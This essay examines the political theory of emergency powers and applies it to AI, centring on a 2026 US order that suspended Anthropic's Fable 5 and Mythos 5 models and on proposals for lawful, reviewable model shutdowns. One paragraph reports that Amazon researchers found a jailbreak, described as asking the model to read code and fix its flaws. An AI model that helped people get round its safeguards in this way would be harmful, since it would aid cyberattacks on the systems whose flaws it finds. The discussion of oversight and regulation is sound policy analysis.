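Political theorists have had much the same argument about climate change. *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change* (Mittiga, 2021) divides a government's legitimacy into two parts. A government has *foundational legitimacy* if it keeps its citizens safe and can continue to do so. It has *contingent legitimacy* if it uses its power in ways they find acceptable, which today usually means respecting elections and individual rights. In other periods people cared more about a ruler's religion or ancestry.

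Governments can normally provide both safety and democracy. When an emergency forces a choice, Mittiga gives priority to safety, because nobody can enjoy democratic rights in a society that has collapsed. A government may then suspend some rights or procedures, but only if nothing else would work in time, the measures have a reasonable chance of success, and they go no further than the danger requires. The government also must not be the source of the danger. Mittiga argues that Chile's government could not justify its 2019 crackdown on protesters on these grounds, because its own use of force was the main threat. He presents this argument as a warning to prevent such emergencies, not as an endorsement of authoritarian rule.

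Lazar and Wallace (2025), in *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation*, reply that Mittiga and others confuse a crisis with an emergency. Anyone can call a situation a crisis, but an emergency is a legal status that the proper authority declares when ordinary laws can't deal with a danger and special powers could. An emergency must also be urgent, sudden and temporary. Climate change is neither sudden nor temporary, so "there is time to make laws." In their view, people who want emergency powers to fight climate change are objecting to democracies' unwillingness to act rather than their inability to do so.

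They also argue that authoritarian governments handle crises worse because leaders cut themselves off from bad news. Chinese officials, for instance, have turned off air-quality monitors when pollution rose. Emergency powers also remain available to the next ruler. In Germany's Weimar Republic, presidents used them so often that rule by decree seemed normal by the time Hitler exploited it.

*How to Confront No Ordinary Danger* (Mittiga, 2025) agrees that emergency powers must be necessary, but argues that there is no good evidence that either democracies or authoritarian states do better on climate change. Corruption and economic development seem to matter more. The paper also rejects the requirement that an emergency be sudden. Mittiga thinks it would be an emergency if scientists discovered an asteroid likely to hit Earth by the end of the century, and countries could avoid catastrophe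 only by starting work now and continuing for decades. For climate change, he proposes protest and citizens' assemblies with legal authority, which he thinks would be more democratic than present governments, even if some of their measures struck people as authoritarian.

The asteroid example shows that a slow danger can be as grave as a sudden one, but not that governments would need to bypass their parliaments, which would have decades to pass laws. Lazar and Wallace are more persuasive on this point, although their argument is less helpful if a majority refuses to protect itself.

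### Is AI a slow danger or a sudden one?

AI poses both slow and sudden dangers. The steady growth in its abilities is like climate change in that governments have known about it for years and have had time to legislate on licensing, audits and liability. But a model that turns out to be dangerous after its release, or a swarm of AI agents breaking into computers, would be a sudden and perhaps brief danger. Emergency powers could be justified in these cases even by Lazar and Wallace's standard.

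Emergency powers may also work better against AI risk than against climate change. Lazar and Wallace point out that no country can stop climate change alone, so any one government would struggle to show that its emergency measures are necessary. With AI, one government can make a company switch off a model within hours if the model runs on the company's own computers. But it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, or shut one down in a country that won't cooperate.

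Their point about bad news applies strongly to AI. Officials already depend on developers for much of their information, and if officials act in secret, outside specialists can't correct their mistakes.

### Disasters that never happen

*Crisis Government's Legitimacy Paradox* (Slate, 2023) identifies a problem with acting early. Traditional theories excuse a government for breaking the rules if the public can see the threat and approves afterwards. But if the government prevents a disaster, nobody sees the emergency that would have justified its action.

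Suppose a government blocks ten AI models, each with an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. There is about a 60% chance that none of them would have caused one. Either way, voters see ten missing products and no disaster, so they could punish a government that protected them or thank one that blocked the models needlessly.

Slate draws on the Talmud for a theory of when governments may act on foresight. With AI, there is also a more practical, though partial, way to check whether a ban was justified, because the blocked model still exists. Independent specialists can test it in isolation and report whether it has the ability officials feared. Tests can't show that a disaster would have happened, but they can reveal that a ban was based on a mistake.

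Chachko and Linos (2024), in *Emergency Powers for Good*, consider emergency measures that change a society permanently instead of returning it to normal. They would allow such measures in stable democracies under four conditions:

- A severe crisis has occurred.
- The measures are transparent and limited in time.
- They have broad political support.
- They do not discriminate, even indirectly, against vulnerable groups.

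President George W. Bush's rescue of the car industry in 2008 passes the test because leaders of both parties supported it. President Trump's border wall and President Biden's cancellation of student debt fail, mainly because they lacked such support.

Their first condition would prevent a government from using such measures before an AI disaster has happened, which is the kind of action Slate wants to justify. The other three conditions are still useful for preventive measures.

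### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A US executive order on reviewing advanced AI models soon tested these ideas. President Trump signed it on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the order covered. Developers would voluntarily give the government access to these models 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners," a term the order does not define. The order invoked no statute and disclaimed any intention to require licenses.

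On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5. Mythos 5, which fewer customers could use, was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Tech Policy Press reports that Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for companies, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

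The Commerce Department let a few American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. That day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. The Commerce Department withdrew the June 12 controls on June 30. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after Anthropic had to disable it.

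Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the administration completed its voluntary review framework in early August but did not publish it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still refusing to release information in early November. Developers have seen what happened to Anthropic, even if they call their participation voluntary. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) similarly argued in June that the executive order had really created a system of compulsory approval.

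### Was the order lawful, justified and fair?

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the document as an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department tell a single company that it needs an export license. Brian Egan, a former legal adviser to the State Department, noted in Just Security on June 15 that the government had not published the order, its reasons, or its legal basis. He thought the most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

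Under that law, releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. But people who use Fable 5 receive its answers, not the model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers whether the answers could count as exports. It objects that the letter required a license for the models and did not mention particular answers, and that the department itself has said potential access alone is not a release. The controls lasted less than three weeks, which left little time for a court to settle the question.

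The evidence is also disputed. The warning apparently came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon sells its own AI models but has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so it had no obvious interest in having Fable 5 withdrawn. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials gave the company only verbal evidence. By Anthropic's account, the method was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but an independent laboratory could check whether other models find these flaws by giving them the same code. If they do, the order did little for security, because attackers could have used another model.

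The administration could say in its defense that it tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to delay the release, but that means officials knew the release was coming. Anthropic says the government had helped test the model's safeguards in the preceding weeks. Even if the jailbreak surprised officials, they could have foreseen the need for a lawful way to stop a dangerous model. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained that there had been "no preparatory work" and no hiring of the necessary experts.

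Critics also suspected a vendetta. The Defense Department had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February over the company's limits on military uses of its models, and had declared it a supply-chain risk. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says it is hard to tell whether officials acted out of concern for safety or to crush a company they disliked. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California found one supply-chain risk designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, but an appeals court upheld another under a different law.

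The quick restoration of Fable 5 and the similar limits on GPT-5.6 suggest that the administration did not act only out of spite. The Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it adds that secret rules would let a president give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other.

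The table compares the June 12 order with the conditions proposed for emergency measures. The conditions from Chachko and Linos apply most naturally to the lasting system of approvals that developed from the order.

| Condition | Source | The order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary means would not work | Mittiga; Lazar and Wallace | Doubtful, since officials knew of the release in advance |
| Reasonable chance of success | Mittiga | Stopped access at once, but other models may have had the same abilities |
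| No wider than necessary | Mittiga | Named only foreigners but cut off everyone |
| Transparent and limited in time | Chachko and Linos | Unpublished at first, and ended when the department chose |
| Broad support | Chachko and Linos | The administration acted alone |
| No discrimination | Chachko and Linos | Singled out one company and all foreigners |

The case supports the fourth step of the argument from speed, since the administration acted within three days of the release and Congress almost certainly would not have. But the need for speed does not explain most of the order's faults. While the model was switched off, officials could have published their reasons or had someone else repeat the test.

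### Acting first, with consent afterwards

Lazar and Wallace observe that constitutional democracies still deliberate in emergencies, but in a different order. The government acts first, and legislators and courts then review what it did. The Center for American Progress proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which Congress would give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law.

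A congressional override may be a weak check. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the emergency that Trump had declared to pay for his border wall. Trump vetoed both resolutions, and Congress lacked the two-thirds majority to override him. Emergencies can also last for decades if nobody has to vote to continue them. One that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025. An emergency power that expires unless the legislature renews it puts the burden of winning a vote on the president instead.

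A law on AI could combine these safeguards as follows:

1. The law specifies a trigger, such as a test in which a model carries out a serious cyberattack despite its safeguards.
2. If a model meets it, the regulator may suspend access immediately. It publishes a summary of its reasons and gives the full evidence to a court and a legislative committee in confidence.
3. Independent specialists repeat the test within two weeks.
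4. The suspension ends after 60 days unless the legislature extends it.

Later approval suits the power to order a model switched off better than it suits most emergency powers, because a company can switch the model back on if the regulator was wrong. The interruption would still harm customers, and the harm could be serious for a hospital that relied on the model. Later approval would be a much weaker check on irreversible acts, such as destroying a model or attacking a foreign data center, so a law should not let officials do these things on the same terms.

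A fixed trigger would miss dangers nobody had foreseen. The law could let officials suspend a model for other reasons, but only for a few days. Expiry dates can also become a formality. Britain's Coronavirus Act had a two-year limit and required a House of Commons vote every six months, and MPs approved every renewal.

### Deciding before the emergency

In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), the literary scholar Elaine Scarry argues that people don't have to choose between thinking and acting quickly, because they can deliberate in advance and turn their conclusions into laws, procedures and habits. She told the *Boston Review* that a surgeon who has rehearsed nine of the ten steps in an operation has attention to spare for the tenth. In a 2003 referendum, about 80% of Swiss voters backed a law that included a duty to build or help pay for fallout shelters, which settled who would get protection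 long before anyone might need it.

Scarry also defends some delays. Hadfield's (2011) review, also titled *Thinking in an Emergency*, quotes her reply to the complaint that consulting Congress would slow the country's entry into war: "That is precisely what the Constitution intended." Procedures for AI could likewise make dangerous activities slow to start and quick to stop. Amodei's proposed waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one would give legislators some time to deliberate.

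The Canadian province of British Columbia has tried planning for wildfires in advance. Lazar and Wallace report that the province sidelined Indigenous communities' knowledge during fires in 2015, and the Tsilhqot'in Nation demanded changes. The new system lets First Nations, towns and the province agree on plans and practice them before a fire, with each using the powers it is best placed to exercise. Lazar and Wallace admit the system is still untested.

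A citizens' assembly could decide in advance what evidence would justify shutting down a widely used AI model, which essential services should keep access, and how much disruption people would accept to avoid a given risk. Officials, developers and hospitals could then rehearse a shutdown. In an emergency, experts would only have to judge whether the evidence met the standard citizens had already agreed. The legal research group LawAI also wants governments to define their response before the next major incident, and to require companies to report incidents.

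Plans work best for events people can imagine. Scarry notes, however, that after the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan, members of neighborhood associations helped clear the rubble. They had never practiced for an earthquake, but they were used to sweeping streets and looking after elderly neighbors together. Similarly, agencies and companies that had rehearsed one kind of AI accident might cope better with another.

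In early December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and urged a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). In Lazar and Wallace's terms, Sanders was proclaiming a crisis, since a senator can't declare a legal emergency. His proposal doesn't bypass democracy, because Congress would have to pass the ban.

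Lazar and Wallace worry that emergency language loses its force with repetition. By late 2024, 2,364 governments had declared climate emergencies, mostly without legal effect, and people who constantly hear the word "emergency" may be slower to leave when a fire approaches. A formal declaration by the president could also give the White House more of the unchecked power it used in June, unless Congress had first specified what the declaration allowed and when it expired.
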